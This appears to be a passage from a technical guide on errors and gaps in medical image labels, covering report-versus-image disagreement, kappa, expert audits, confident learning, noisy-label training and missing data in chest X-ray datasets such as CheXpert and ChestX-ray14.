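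Many of the old lymphadenopathy labels came from reports that only mentioned small lymph nodes, which everybody has. Nobody had specified how large a node must be to count as lymphadenopathy, and a better labeling program cannot fix that by itself. A language model's labels also depend on its instructions. Yamagishi's team told GPT-5.4 to count "possible" findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent.

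Combining labels from several models improves accuracy slightly. On 100 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, the original CT-RATE labels had an average F1 score of 93.8%, GPT-5.4's labels 95.1%, and the majority vote of three models 96.0%. But agreement between models doesn't prove that their labels are accurate, since they can make the same mistake. *Med-AR* (2026) compares the labels of seven language models on the same reports and finds that most of the remaining disagreements were over synonyms. It also warns that without expert labels, the comparison can't show whether the models were right.

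A developer can check a label faster if the labeling program also returns the words it relied on. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) trains language models to do this, so a reviewer can read one sentence instead of a whole report. The models are small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so the hospital doesn't have to send reports to an outside company.

### Why a sound report and its image can disagree

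Even a program that interpreted every report correctly would produce some labels that do not match the images. Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, gave 1,000 chest X-ray studies to one group of radiologists and the matching reports to another. Only the image readers found an abnormality in 239 cases, and only the report readers did in 194.

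Most of the disagreements arose because radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question and leave out what does not bear on it, such as surgical staples, a catheter everyone knows about, or an elderly patient's worn spine. The image readers found a foreign object or medical device in 186 studies, while the report readers found one in 81.

In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared two sets of labels for the 500 studies in CheXpert's test set. Radiologists who saw only the images made one set, and a radiologist who saw only the reports' Impression sections made the other. Another radiologist then looked at both and explained why they differed.

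- In 101 studies, the image readers saw an enlarged heart and the report reader recorded none. Patients in intensive care have X-rays again and again, and radiologists there often mention a large heart only when it has changed.
- In 65 studies, the report reader recorded fluid around the lung and the image readers did not. The reporting radiologist often had an earlier X-ray and could write that the fluid had decreased. Without the earlier image, the little that remained was too faint to count.
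- Some findings appeared in the body of the report but not in its Impression, which was the only part the report reader saw.

The disagreements also included real mistakes, such as a report that failed to mention fluid, but often everyone had done the job properly. The labels cause problems when a developer uses them to train a model that is given only one image. The model learns that some large hearts are normal, and it has to find fluid that a radiologist could recognise only by comparing two images.

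To close the gap, Jain and colleagues trained a program to predict, from the report, what radiologists would see in the image. Its labels agreed better with the image readers' labels than those of the radiologist who read the reports. Part of that advantage arose because the report reader had been instructed to leave a general category blank whenever a more specific one applied.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

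Two people who both call most images abnormal will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the two agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The numbers that Olatunji and colleagues published are enough to work it out for "abnormal":

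| | Report abnormal | Report normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image abnormal | 489 | 239 | 728 |
| Image normal | 194 | 78 | 272 |
| Total | 683 | 317 | 1,000 |

The two groups agreed on 489 + 78 = 567 of the 1,000 studies, so p<sub>o</sub> is 0.567. By chance they would both say "abnormal" in 0.728 × 0.683 of cases and both say "normal" in 0.272 × 0.317, for a total of 0.583. Kappa is (0.567 − 0.583) / (1 − 0.583), or about −0.04. The reports did no better than chance at predicting whether an image reader would find something abnormal, even though the F1 score for the same data is 0.69. Olatunji's team chose difficult studies, and "abnormal" is a vague category. For consolidation, a more definite finding, the published figures give a kappa of about 0.3.

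Kappa values above 0.8 are commonly considered almost perfect agreement, 0.6 to 0.8 substantial and 0.4 to 0.6 moderate. The lymphadenopathy labels in CT-RATE had a kappa of only 0.31 against GPT-5.4's labels, although the two matched 79.4% of the time. Jain and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.31 to 0.43 between image readers and report readers, depending on how they counted uncertain reports. Kappa was 0.74 for medical devices, which are easy to see, and at most 0.34 for an enlarged heart.

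Kappa can also be low for rare findings even when readers agree on nearly every image. Suppose two readers each find a collapsed lung in 10 of 1,000 X-rays, and 5 of these are the same X-rays. They agree on 99% of the images, but kappa is only 0.49, because two readers who each mark 1% of images as positive would agree on 98% by chance. Kappa is best reported with the raw counts.

### Readers, panels and biopsies

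Having specialists read the images avoids the problems with reports, but specialists' readings vary. Steiner and Shetty (2019), in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, report that the same radiologists found about 79% of the collapsed lungs in ChestX-ray14 images but only 52% in images from an Indian hospital group. The benchmark was the judgment of a panel of three radiologists, who discussed their disagreements online and anonymously so that seniority could not decide them.

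A panel of three radiologists that discusses cases can do better than a majority vote, because a radiologist who notices something subtle can point it out to the other two instead of being outvoted. Steiner and Shetty's team published labels from such a panel for 4,374 ChestX-ray14 images, so anyone using that dataset can test against these better labels for free.

Adding more readers cannot remove all disagreement. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026), 17 chest radiologists checked labels that language models had extracted from reports, with three radiologists for each of 1,000 X-rays. Kappa was 0.74 or higher for most findings but 0.48 for airspace opacity, the cloudy patches that pneumonia typically causes. These figures overstate agreement because the team compared each radiologist with a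 majority that included that radiologist's own vote.

In 619 of the 1,000 X-rays, at least two of the three radiologists did not fully accept the language models' labels. The number is high partly because Wei's team had selected images with several findings, which gave the models more to get wrong, and partly because the team counted "agree mostly" as disagreement, since the radiologists had not distinguished it consistently from full agreement. For the final benchmark, the team took 200 X-rays from those on which at least two radiologists had agreed with every label. These labels are trustworthy, but the selection removed many of the images that specialists find debatable, so a model may perform better on the benchmark than in a clinic.

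A biopsy or clinical follow-up provides evidence from outside the image, but doctors mainly biopsy lesions that worry them. A collection of only biopsied skin lesions therefore includes harmless lesions that looked dangerous but leaves out ordinary moles.

Evidence about the patient can also describe the image poorly, as when a laboratory test confirms a pneumonia that barely shows on the X-ray. CheXpert's pneumonia label is meant to mark images that suggest an infection, whether or not a test confirmed it. A developer has to decide whether the model should identify confirmed pneumonia or images that suggest it, because the same image can need a different label in each case.

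To save money, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues suggest having experts label the test set, where accuracy matters most, and less experienced people label the training data.

### What specialists found in public datasets

Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist, checked two well-known collections by eye in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). For ChestX-ray14, he judged 50 images per label under two rules. Under the permissive rule, he accepted a label if the finding could plausibly be there. Under the stricter rule, he stayed closer to normal clinical practice. The table compares the labels' PPV under each rule with the figure that the dataset's makers published.

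| Label | Permissive rule | Clinical rule | Makers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | none |

The makers had measured how well their software read reports, using a different dataset, so some of the gap comes from the difference between reports and images. The emphysema labels failed because emphysema is a lung disease, but "subcutaneous emphysema" is air trapped under the skin. Of the images labeled emphysema, 86% showed subcutaneous emphysema.

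The pneumothorax labels are less reliable than they first appear. In 80% of the images labeled pneumothorax, the patient already had a chest drain, a tube that treats a collapsed lung, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed. Among the images without a drain, the PPV was 60%. A model trained on these labels could learn to detect drains, which would not help it find patients who still need one.

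The other collection was MURA, about 40,000 X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders that Stanford radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal during their daily work. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 studies without seeing the original labels. Against his readings, MURA's labels had 80% sensitivity and 75% specificity. MURA had labelled as abnormal 92% of the studies with fractures but only 60% of those with worn joints. The MURA paper did not define "abnormal", and radiologists may well differ on whether a worn joint in an older patient counts. Oakden-Rayner was the only reader, so some of these disagreements may have been his errors.

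Rafferty and Rajan repeated the exercise on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert with two radiologists. Each radiologist looked at 120 images from each dataset, 20 for each of six labels, and agreed or disagreed with the label.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR, radiologists 1 and 2 | CheXpert, radiologists 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
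| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |
| All | 52%, 59% | 49%, 50% |

They then read the original reports for the images on which at least one radiologist had disputed the label. The report supported the radiologist in 64 of 70 cases in CheXpert and 61 of 71 in MIMIC-CXR, so in most of these cases the labelling software had misread the report. Because MIMIC-CXR's reports are available, developers can use a language model to reread them and correct the labels without re-examining the images.

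The percentages are rough because there are only 20 images per label. An agreement of 9 in 20, for example, is compatible with a true rate from 26% to 66%. The overall figures also give each label equal weight, although images with no finding are much more common than images with pneumothorax. Weighting the labels by their frequency in the data that Rafferty and Rajan prepared for their cross-dataset tests raises agreement to about 69% and 73% for MIMIC-CXR and to about 55% and 57% for CheXpert.

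The lung cancer figures are the least reliable. Neither dataset has a lung cancer label, so Rafferty and Rajan used the label "lung lesion" instead, on a radiologist's advice. A radiologist who saw a harmless nodule could fairly reject "lung cancer" even though the original "lung lesion" label was right. The radiologists also judged frontal views, on which a small pneumothorax is hard to see, and could answer only yes or no.

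Some of Rafferty and Rajan's counts do not add up. For MIMIC-CXR, they list 61 reports that supported the radiologist, 8 that supported the label and 5 that supported neither, which makes 74 reports for 71 images. They also state that the two radiologists disagreed on 24 of the 120 images, but one radiologist disputed 58 labels and the other 49, covering 71 images in total, which implies 35 disagreements. A few miscounted images would not change the finding that pneumonia and pneumothorax scored below 50% with both radiologists in both datasets.

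### Auditing the example collection

Developers can run the same kind of expert audit on their own dataset, starting with a written definition of the label. In Oakden-Rayner's review, changing only the rule for what counted as "infiltration", a loose term for cloudy patches in the lung, changed the label's PPV from 66% to 36%. For the example collection, the definition could be "a patch in the lung that a radiologist would report as possible pneumonia from this image alone".

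The developers then draw random samples from the images labelled pneumonia and from those labelled negative, preferably with no patient appearing twice. Checking only the positive labels, as Oakden-Rayner did for ChestX-ray14, gives a PPV but cannot show how many cases the labels miss. The developers shuffle the two samples together and hide the labels, because readers who see a label may lean towards agreeing with it. At least two radiologists read every image independently and may answer "cannot tell", and another settles disagreements. The kappa between the first two readers measures their agreement, which indicates how clear the question was.

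Suppose the readers examine 200 images labelled pneumonia and 200 labelled negative. They confirm pneumonia in 130 of the first group and find it in 4 of the second. The PPV of the labels is 130 / 200, or 65%. The Wilson method, which Yamagishi and colleagues also used, gives a 95% interval for a proportion p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 130 out of 200 this gives 58% to 71%.

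To estimate sensitivity, the developers have to scale each sample up to its group. About 650 of the 1,000 pneumonia labels are correct, and about 180 (2%) of the 9,000 negative labels are missed cases. Calculating sensitivity directly from the 400 pooled images would give 130 / 134, or 97%, which is too high because the audit included a fifth of the positive labels but only 2% of the negative ones.

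| | Pneumonia on review | No pneumonia on review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pneumonia | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |
| Labelled negative | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 830 | 9,170 | 10,000 |

The sensitivity of the labels is 650 / 830, or 78%, and their specificity is 8,820 / 9,170, or 96%. Nearly 95% of all labels are correct, compared with 92% if every image were labeled negative. Kappa is 0.68.

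The sensitivity estimate depends on only four images, the pneumonia cases that readers found among 200 negatives. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 200 runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, or between about 70 and 450 missed cases. Even with the PPV held at 65%, the sensitivity could be from 59% to 90%. Reader error adds to this uncertainty, because if the readers wrongly saw pneumonia in 1% of healthy images, about two of the four cases would be false. It is worth having someone recheck those four images, with the reports if possible. Reading 1,000 negatives instead of 200, and finding 20 cases, would narrow the sensitivity range to between 70% and 85%. The specificity barely changes in any of these scenarios.

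The overall PPV may also hide a difference between the hospitals. About 80 of the 200 positive images would come from hospital A and 120 from hospital B, so an overall PPV of 65% could mean that 85% of A's positive labels and 52% of B's were right. The developers should calculate the figures for each hospital, even though the confidence intervals will be wider.

These errors distort any test that uses the labels. A model that detected pneumonia perfectly would call 830 images positive, and only 650 of them would carry the label. Scored against the labels, it would have a sensitivity of 65% and a PPV of 78%. A worse model that learned to copy the labelling software's mistakes could easily score higher. The developers should therefore have specialists relabel the whole test set, even if the training labels stay as they are.

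The audit corrects only the images that the readers saw. They found 70 of the roughly 350 false pneumonia labels, and reading the other 800 positive images would find the rest. Pneumonia cases wrongly labeled negative are much harder to find. About 176 remain among the 8,800 unread negatives, so radiologists reading in random order would read about 50 images for every case they found, unless software that searches for wrong labels could tell them which images to read first.

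## Using a trained model to find wrong labels

A trained model lets radiologists start with the labels most likely to be wrong instead of checking images in random order. After training on the example collection's own labels, the model gives every image a probability of pneumonia. Among X-rays labelled negative, one with a probability of 0.9 should be rechecked before one with a probability of 0.02. The weakness is that the model learned what pneumonia looks like from the same labels it is supposed to check.

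### How confident learning works

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed a procedure for finding wrong labels with a trained model and released it as a free software package, cleanlab. The procedure needs only the labels and the model's predicted probabilities, so it works with any kind of model that produces them.

1. Get a prediction for each image from a model that did not train on it. Developers can divide the images into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and rotate. All of a patient's images belong in the same part.
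2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the mean predicted probability of that class among the images that carry its label.
3. Count each image under the class whose threshold it reaches. If it reaches several, the most probable class counts. If it reaches none, the image stays out of the count.
4. Scale the counts up to the whole dataset to estimate how many labels are wrong.
5. Rank the suspects, starting with those where the model most strongly prefers another class to the label, and send them for review.

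Suppose that in the example collection the mean pneumonia probability is 0.40 among images labelled pneumonia, and the mean negative probability is 0.93 among images labelled negative. An X-ray labelled negative then counts as likely pneumonia if its pneumonia probability is at least 0.40, even when the model gives negative a higher probability. This low threshold makes sense because a model trained on few pneumonia cases gives low pneumonia probabilities even to typical ones. An X-ray labelled pneumonia counts as likely negative only if its pneumonia probability is 0.07 or less.

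| | Likely pneumonia | Likely negative | Not counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pneumonia | 480 | 120 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Labelled negative | 70 | 6,930 | 2,000 | 9,000 |

The estimated number of images with label i and true class j is

(C<sub>ij</sub> / sum of row i) × N<sub>i</sub>

where C<sub>ij</sub> is the count in the table, the row sum leaves out the uncounted images, and N<sub>i</sub> is the number of images with label i. Of the 600 counted images labelled pneumonia, 120 (20%) look negative, which scales up to 200 of the 1,000. Of the 7,000 counted negatives, 70 (1%) look like pneumonia, which scales up to 90 of the 9,000. The estimate is therefore 290 wrong labels, or 2.9%. The expert audit put the figure at about 530.

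The radiologists review the 190 suspects. Suppose they find that 85 of the 120 pneumonia labels and 35 of the 70 negative labels are wrong. Half of the negatives they read would then be missed pneumonia cases, compared with one in 50 if they read the negatives in random order. But about 410 of the 530 wrong labels would still be in the collection, and the procedure's output would not show that.

### Mistakes that the model learns

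Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method identifies exactly which labels are wrong. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the individual image. A leopard image may be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but those probabilities must be the same for every leopard image.

Diagnostic labels often break this condition. Most of the ChestX-ray14 images labelled emphysema that Oakden-Rayner examined showed air under the skin instead. A model trained on these labels would learn to give such images a high probability of emphysema, so confident learning would not flag them. It might even flag the few real cases of emphysema, because they look unusual for their label. Label errors from misreading a report are easier to catch if nothing in the X-ray correlates with the misread wording, because the model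 can't learn the mistake from the images.

A large test of the method comes from outside medicine. RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages, released through lawsuits against US tobacco companies, with 16 labels such as letter, memo and invoice. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven student volunteers checked every page over about two years, using criteria the team had to write because the original release had none. Of the 40,000 test pages, 4,719 (11.8%) had a wrong or doubtful label.

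Larson and Leach ran confident learning with eleven models trained on the original labels. Depending on the model, it estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the test labels were wrong, and it found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. The model with the highest accuracy on the original labels gave the lowest estimate and found the fewest mistakes, probably because part of its accuracy came from learning the wrong labels. Of the test pages labeled as letters, 30.7% were mislabeled, mostly because they were really memos or fitted no category. Confident learning found 12.3% of these.

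Some of this gap depends on what counts as a wrong label. The reviewers applied criteria written after the fact, and they agreed well but not perfectly on a sample (kappa 0.74). The test was also harder than it should have been, because about a third of the test pages had a near copy among the training pages, perhaps with the same wrong label. Hospital datasets also have vague definitions and repeated patients, so there is little reason to expect better results from them.

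The ranking was still useful. If reviewers had read the 4,719 pages that the method ranked as most suspicious, they would have found wrong labels on 34.5% to 40.0% of them, about three times the rate from reading pages in random order. Developers can use confident learning to decide what to read first, but they need a random audit to find out how many labels are wrong.

### Tests on medical images

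In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) planted random errors in 5% of the labels of four small medical datasets and looked for them with confident learning and with their own method, ALED. ALED takes the features the network computes for each image just before classifying it, and fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the features of each class. It flags an image if its features are more than twice as likely under the other class's distribution as under that of the class it is labeled as. The table gives the share of planted errors that each method found using one type of network, pretrained on everyday photographs.

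| Dataset | Confident learning | ALED |
|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 42.3% | 84.7% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 28.9% | 90.7% |
| RetinaMNIST (retinal photographs) | 14.2% | 46.9% |
| BreastMNIST (breast ultrasound) | 0.0% | 7.4% |

On the chest X-rays, 94.2% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong, so it raised few false alarms, but it missed many errors. Both methods failed on BreastMNIST, which has only 546 training images.

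Random label errors are the easiest to find because no pattern in the images supports them. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) found in *CleanPatrick* that confident learning ranked real label errors in skin photographs no better than chance.

Other methods track the model's behavior during training. In *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026) record each image's loss, the gap between the model's score and the label, over many passes through the data, and send the suspicious images to senior physicians. Loss does not always stay high for a wrong label, though this is usually assumed. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a quarter of the hand-drawn outlines of heart chambers on ultrasound images. When the faults were incomplete outlines, high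 loss identified 32% of them, while a measure of how much the network's gradients (the signals that adjust it) varied from pass to pass identified 86%.

Developers can test any of these methods on their own data if they have done an expert audit. The audit of the example collection found 70 false pneumonia labels among 200. If the search had flagged 17 of those 70, its sensitivity for that kind of error would be about 24%. The four missed cases the audit found are too few for a similar estimate. A larger test is possible with the public ChestX-ray14 dataset, because a board of radiologists reassessed about 30,000 of its images for a pneumonia competition. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* uses the old and new labels as a benchmark for cleaning methods.

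### Random and systematic errors in training

Why does a model often survive random errors? Suppose a fault flips every label, in either direction, with the same probability η. An image whose true chance of disease is p then carries a positive label with probability

η + (1 − 2η)p

When labels are flipped at random with error rate η, the probability of a positive label still rises with the true probability p as long as η is below one half, so a model that learns it perfectly ranks the images in the right order. However, the model needs more images to learn it. By a classical rule, a label with error rate η is worth about (1 − 2η)² of a correct one, which is 0.21 at an error rate of 27.2%. Systematic errors do not average out, and training on more images with the same errors only reinforces them.

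Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, compared a model's labelling errors with random errors at the same error rate. They trained models on a few expert labels plus thousands of labels from BiomedCLIP, a general medical image model, then repeated the training with random errors in place of BiomedCLIP's. On PatchCamelyon, a set of small images of lymph node tissue with or without cancer, BiomedCLIP mislabelled 27.2%. Training on its labels gave an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.85, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 for labels with random errors. On skin images, AUROC was also higher with random errors, by 0.08 to 0.20.

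On ChestX-ray14 the result reversed, and BiomedCLIP's labels were better by 0.03 to 0.04. Most findings in that dataset are rare. If a finding is present in 200 of 10,000 X-rays and 28.3% of the labels are flipped at random, about 143 true positives remain among roughly 2,770 false ones, so only 5% of the positive labels are correct. BiomedCLIP only sorted the X-rays into normal and abnormal, but that still gives some information about most findings. This comparison is also less reliable than the other two because the "correct" labels were themselves mined from radiology reports.

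*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results. Ma and colleagues corrupted half the training labels of PathMNIST, a set of images of nine kinds of bowel tissue. Ordinary training still reached 93.0% accuracy when the errors were random, but 76.3% when the wrong labels named tissues that resembled the true one. Both figures depend on stopping training at the right moment, which they chose with a validation set. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 52.3% with random errors and 56.5% with lookalike errors, because the network had begun to memorise individual wrong labels.

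### Why the test labels come first

Random errors in the test labels lower every good model's score, but systematic errors, which the audit suggested the example collection has, can make a model that copies them score higher than a better one. For example, a test set might have 1,000 images, 100 of them with the wrong one of two labels. Model A is right on 95% of images, whatever the label. Model B is equally good where the labels are correct, but it has learned the mistakes in the training labels and repeats 80 of the 100 wrong ones. Measured against the given labels, model A scores 86% and model B 93.5%, although model A is right on 95% of the images and model B on only 87.5%.

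| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly | 950 | 875 |
| Predictions that match the label | 860 | 935 |

Model A loses nine points because the faulty labels count its correct predictions as errors, and model B leads by 7.5 points. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) also warns that accuracy measured against faulty labels can be far higher than accuracy measured against correct ones.

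Faulty test labels can also hide the harm that label errors do to a model. *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* reports the effect of adding random errors to the labels of three chest X-ray datasets. On the dataset whose diseases a radiologist had confirmed with CT scans, AUROC fell significantly with 2% or more added errors. On ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, it did not fall significantly even at 16%. This is probably because the public labels were already too unreliable for the extra errors to show, rather than because the models are robust. Doctors in the same study found those labels only 65% to 80% accurate.

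Developers should correct the test labels before the training labels. Otherwise they cannot tell whether cleaning the training data helped, and a model trained on cleaner data may even score worse. Specialists should also reread images on which the model's prediction matches the label. If they reviewed only the 65 images on which model B's prediction differs from the label, they would correct 20 labels and miss the 80 wrong labels that B's predictions match. B's measured accuracy would rise from 93.5% to 95.5%, but its true accuracy would still be 87.5%.

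Dropping the disputed test images takes less work but is just as misleading, because readers tend to disagree on the difficult ones. If a model is right on 95% of 850 clear images and 65% of 150 disputed ones, its accuracy is 90.5%, and dropping the disputed images raises it to 95%. The example collection has the same problem, because someone removed hospital A's 300 uncertain X-rays.

Larson and Leach measured the effect with four language models that had not trained on RVL-CDIP's labels. Each model classified the test pages from their text, using three prompts. In all twelve combinations, accuracy was 0.5 to 0.9 points higher when the mislabelled pages were removed than when the correctable ones were restored with corrected labels. The difference looks small because the restored pages made up about 3% of the test set. For one model, Llama 4 Maverick, the published figures imply an accuracy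 of roughly 52% on the restored pages, against 73.5% on the rest.

### What to do with suspects in the training data

Relabelling by a specialist is the best choice when there is money for it, because it keeps the difficult images and gives them better labels. When Larson and Leach retrained 13 models on corrected RVL-CDIP labels, all 13 improved on documents from other sources, by 1.6 to 9.6 points. Some of that gain may have arisen because the same team's criteria defined the labels of the new documents.

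Automatically replacing flagged labels with the model's predictions is much riskier. Only 40% to 57% of the pages that confident learning flagged in RVL-CDIP had a wrong label, so replacing every flagged label would have introduced about as many errors as it fixed. Islam and colleagues tried automatic replacement on their heart outlines. When 12.5% of the outlines had the same fault, an incomplete left ventricle, replacement raised the overlap between the faulty outlines and the true ones from 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. When half the outlines had that fault, the overlap rose only to 0.69, because the network had learned to draw the ventricle incomplete.

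Dropping suspect images from the training data is less harmful than dropping them from the test set, because it does not distort the measurement of the model's performance. Chaudhry and colleagues introduced errors into 10% of the PneumoniaMNIST labels, removed the suspects and retrained. Errors on a clean test set fell by 33.8% with ALED and by 6.2% with confident learning. They argue that in a large dataset a missed label error does more harm than the loss of a good image. This argument is reasonable for common findings but doubtful for rare ones. In the example collection, dropping the 120 suspects labelled pneumonia would discard 35 real cases, probably the faint ones that a detector most needs to learn.

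Northcutt and colleagues compensate for dropped images by giving the remaining ones more weight in training. The weight for a class is the estimated number of images that truly belong to it, divided by the estimated number of those that are labelled correctly. For pneumonia in the worked matrix, this is (800 + 90) / 800, or 1.11. The correction restores the balance between classes, but it cannot replace kinds of image that are no longer in the dataset. Developers can instead keep suspect images at a lower weight, for example by counting each as a fifth of an ordinary image.

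The remaining option is to keep the labels as they are and use a training method that tolerates errors. In co-teaching, for example, two networks train together, and each picks the images with the smallest loss for the other to learn from. Ma and colleagues tested ten such methods. On PathMNIST with lookalike errors in half the labels, seven of the ten beat ordinary training, and co-teaching raised accuracy from 76.3% to 89.6%. With such errors in a fifth of the labels, seven of the ten did worse than ordinary training that stopped at the right moment. All ten performed much worse on datasets with heavy or real labelling errors. Methods that favour small losses also tend to neglect rare diseases, whose images are hard to learn even with correct labels.

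A small set of expert labels can sometimes replace the doubtful ones. On PatchCamelyon, Xu and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.94 from 1,000 expert labels alone, and adding 50,000 labels from BiomedCLIP lowered it to 0.86. With only 10 expert labels, the same addition raised it from 0.58 to 0.85. Averaged over all findings in ChestX-ray14, the extra labels stopped helping at between 250 and 500 expert labels, but for pneumonia they still helped at 5,000. The developers of a pneumonia detector would therefore have to train it with and without the extra labels and compare the results on a test set that specialists have relabelled.

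## Missing labels, records and images

Methods for finding wrong labels work only on images that have labels. Many images in public datasets have none, and others lack the patient's age or part of the examination. These gaps need different treatment. Without a label, developers do not know whether the patient has the disease. Missing metadata, such as an age or a scanner name, does not affect the image or the diagnosis but limits the checks that developers can make. A missing image or view removes part of the evidence for the diagnosis.

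### The completeness check

Developers first have to find out how the dataset marks missing values. Garbin and colleagues list "Unknown" as one of the values in CheXpert's column for sex, and a program that counts only empty cells would miss it. Other datasets use 0, 99 or −1. Some programs also turn empty cells into 0 when they read a column as numbers, which in a pneumonia column would wrongly record that the patient does not have pneumonia.

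The developers then calculate the share missing for each item, separately by hospital and by diagnosis. The result for the example collection might look like this. The last row counts images from examinations with no side view.

| Missing item | A, pneumonia | A, negative | B, pneumonia | B, negative | All pneumonia | All negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
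| Sex | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Side view | 70% | 45% | 85% | 60% | 79% | 48% |

Across the whole collection, the patient's age is missing almost three times as often for images labelled pneumonia as for negative ones. Within hospital B it is missing equally often for the two groups, so the overall difference arises only because B has both the missing ages and most of the pneumonia labels. Side views, however, are missing more often for pneumonia images at both hospitals, perhaps because patients too ill to stand have a single X-ray taken in bed.

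A simple test of whether absence predicts the label is to ignore the images and use the gap itself as a score, 1 if the age is missing and 0 if it is present. For a yes-or-no score,

AUROC = (1 + sensitivity − share of negatives called positive) / 2

which gives (1 + 0.36 − 0.127) / 2, or 0.62, for the whole collection. A program that has never seen an X-ray therefore does better than chance. Repeating the test within hospital B gives 0.5 for age but about 0.63 for the side view.

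Small differences can arise by luck, so the developers also need a significance test. Suppose that age were missing from 450 of hospital B's 600 pneumonia images and from 1,050 of its 1,900 negative ones, or 75% against 55%. The chi-squared statistic for a two-by-two table with cells a, b, c and d is

n(ad − bc)² / ((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The chi-squared statistic here is 2,500 × (450 × 850 − 150 × 1,050)² / (600 × 1,900 × 1,500 × 1,000), or 74. By chance alone, it would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. The test assumes that the images are independent, but images from the same patient are not. Patients have 2.5 images on average, so it is safer to run the test on one randomly chosen image per patient.

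### Why a value is missing

The right remedy depends on why the value is missing, and statisticians distinguish three situations.

Data are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap does not depend on the patient. Nikolov and colleagues mention network errors and decaying storage media as causes of damaged files. If a network fault wipes the header of one X-ray in fifty, regardless of the patient, the remaining X-rays are still a representative sample.

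Data are misleadingly called "missing at random" when the chance of a gap depends only on things the dataset records. *Generative adversarial networks for imputing missing data for big data clinical research* describes 141,516 diabetes patients in Hong Kong, 49% of whom had no result for a urine test of kidney damage, because primary care there did not routinely collect it before 2010. Among patients seen in the same year, those with and without a result should be alike apart from other recorded differences. The dataset therefore has to record the year of the visit for these gaps to count as missing at random.

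Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even among patients whose recorded data are the same. For example, US privacy rules lead many hospitals to remove or group ages over 89. If a hospital deletes these ages, filling the gaps with estimates from the remaining ages will give values that are too low.

Little's test checks whether data are missing completely at random by comparing the recorded values of patients with different patterns of gaps. *Physical measures of physical functioning as prognostic factors*, the protocol for a study of neck pain, specifies this test before missing values are filled in. A significant result rules out that the gaps are completely random, but it cannot show that they depend only on recorded variables, because that would require the missing values themselves. Asking the hospital how the gaps arose is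 often more informative than any test, though in the example collection nobody knows who to ask at hospital B.

### A blank label is not a negative one

Software extracted the labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR-JPG from radiology reports. A blank label means only that the software found no mention of the finding, which the radiologist may still have seen.

The table of label frequencies in *CheXpert* does not separate blanks from negatives, and it lists 89% of studies as negative for pneumonia. Garbin and colleagues do separate them, counting training images instead of studies:

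| Finding | Positive | Ruled out in the report | Uncertain | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2.7% | 1.3% | 8.4% | 87.6% |
| Cardiomegaly | 12.1% | 5.0% | 3.6% | 79.3% |
| Pleural effusion | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.2% | 40.4% |
| Pneumothorax | 8.7% | 25.2% | 1.4% | 64.7% |

Only one in 71 of the images that a user would count as negative for pneumonia has a report that rules it out. The same datasheet describes all images as complete, with no information missing from any of them. Every image does have a row with all fourteen label columns, but most of the cells in those columns are empty.

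Most blank labels are probably negatives. *CLEAR* (2025), which proposes a way to evaluate radiology reports, notes that radiologists often leave normal findings unstated, so "unmentioned" overlaps heavily with "negative". For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues had two radiologists reread CheXpert images and compared their answers with the original reports to find out how often a finding was present despite a blank label.

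| Finding | Seen on the image, not in the report | Not in the report, seen on the image |
|---|---|---|
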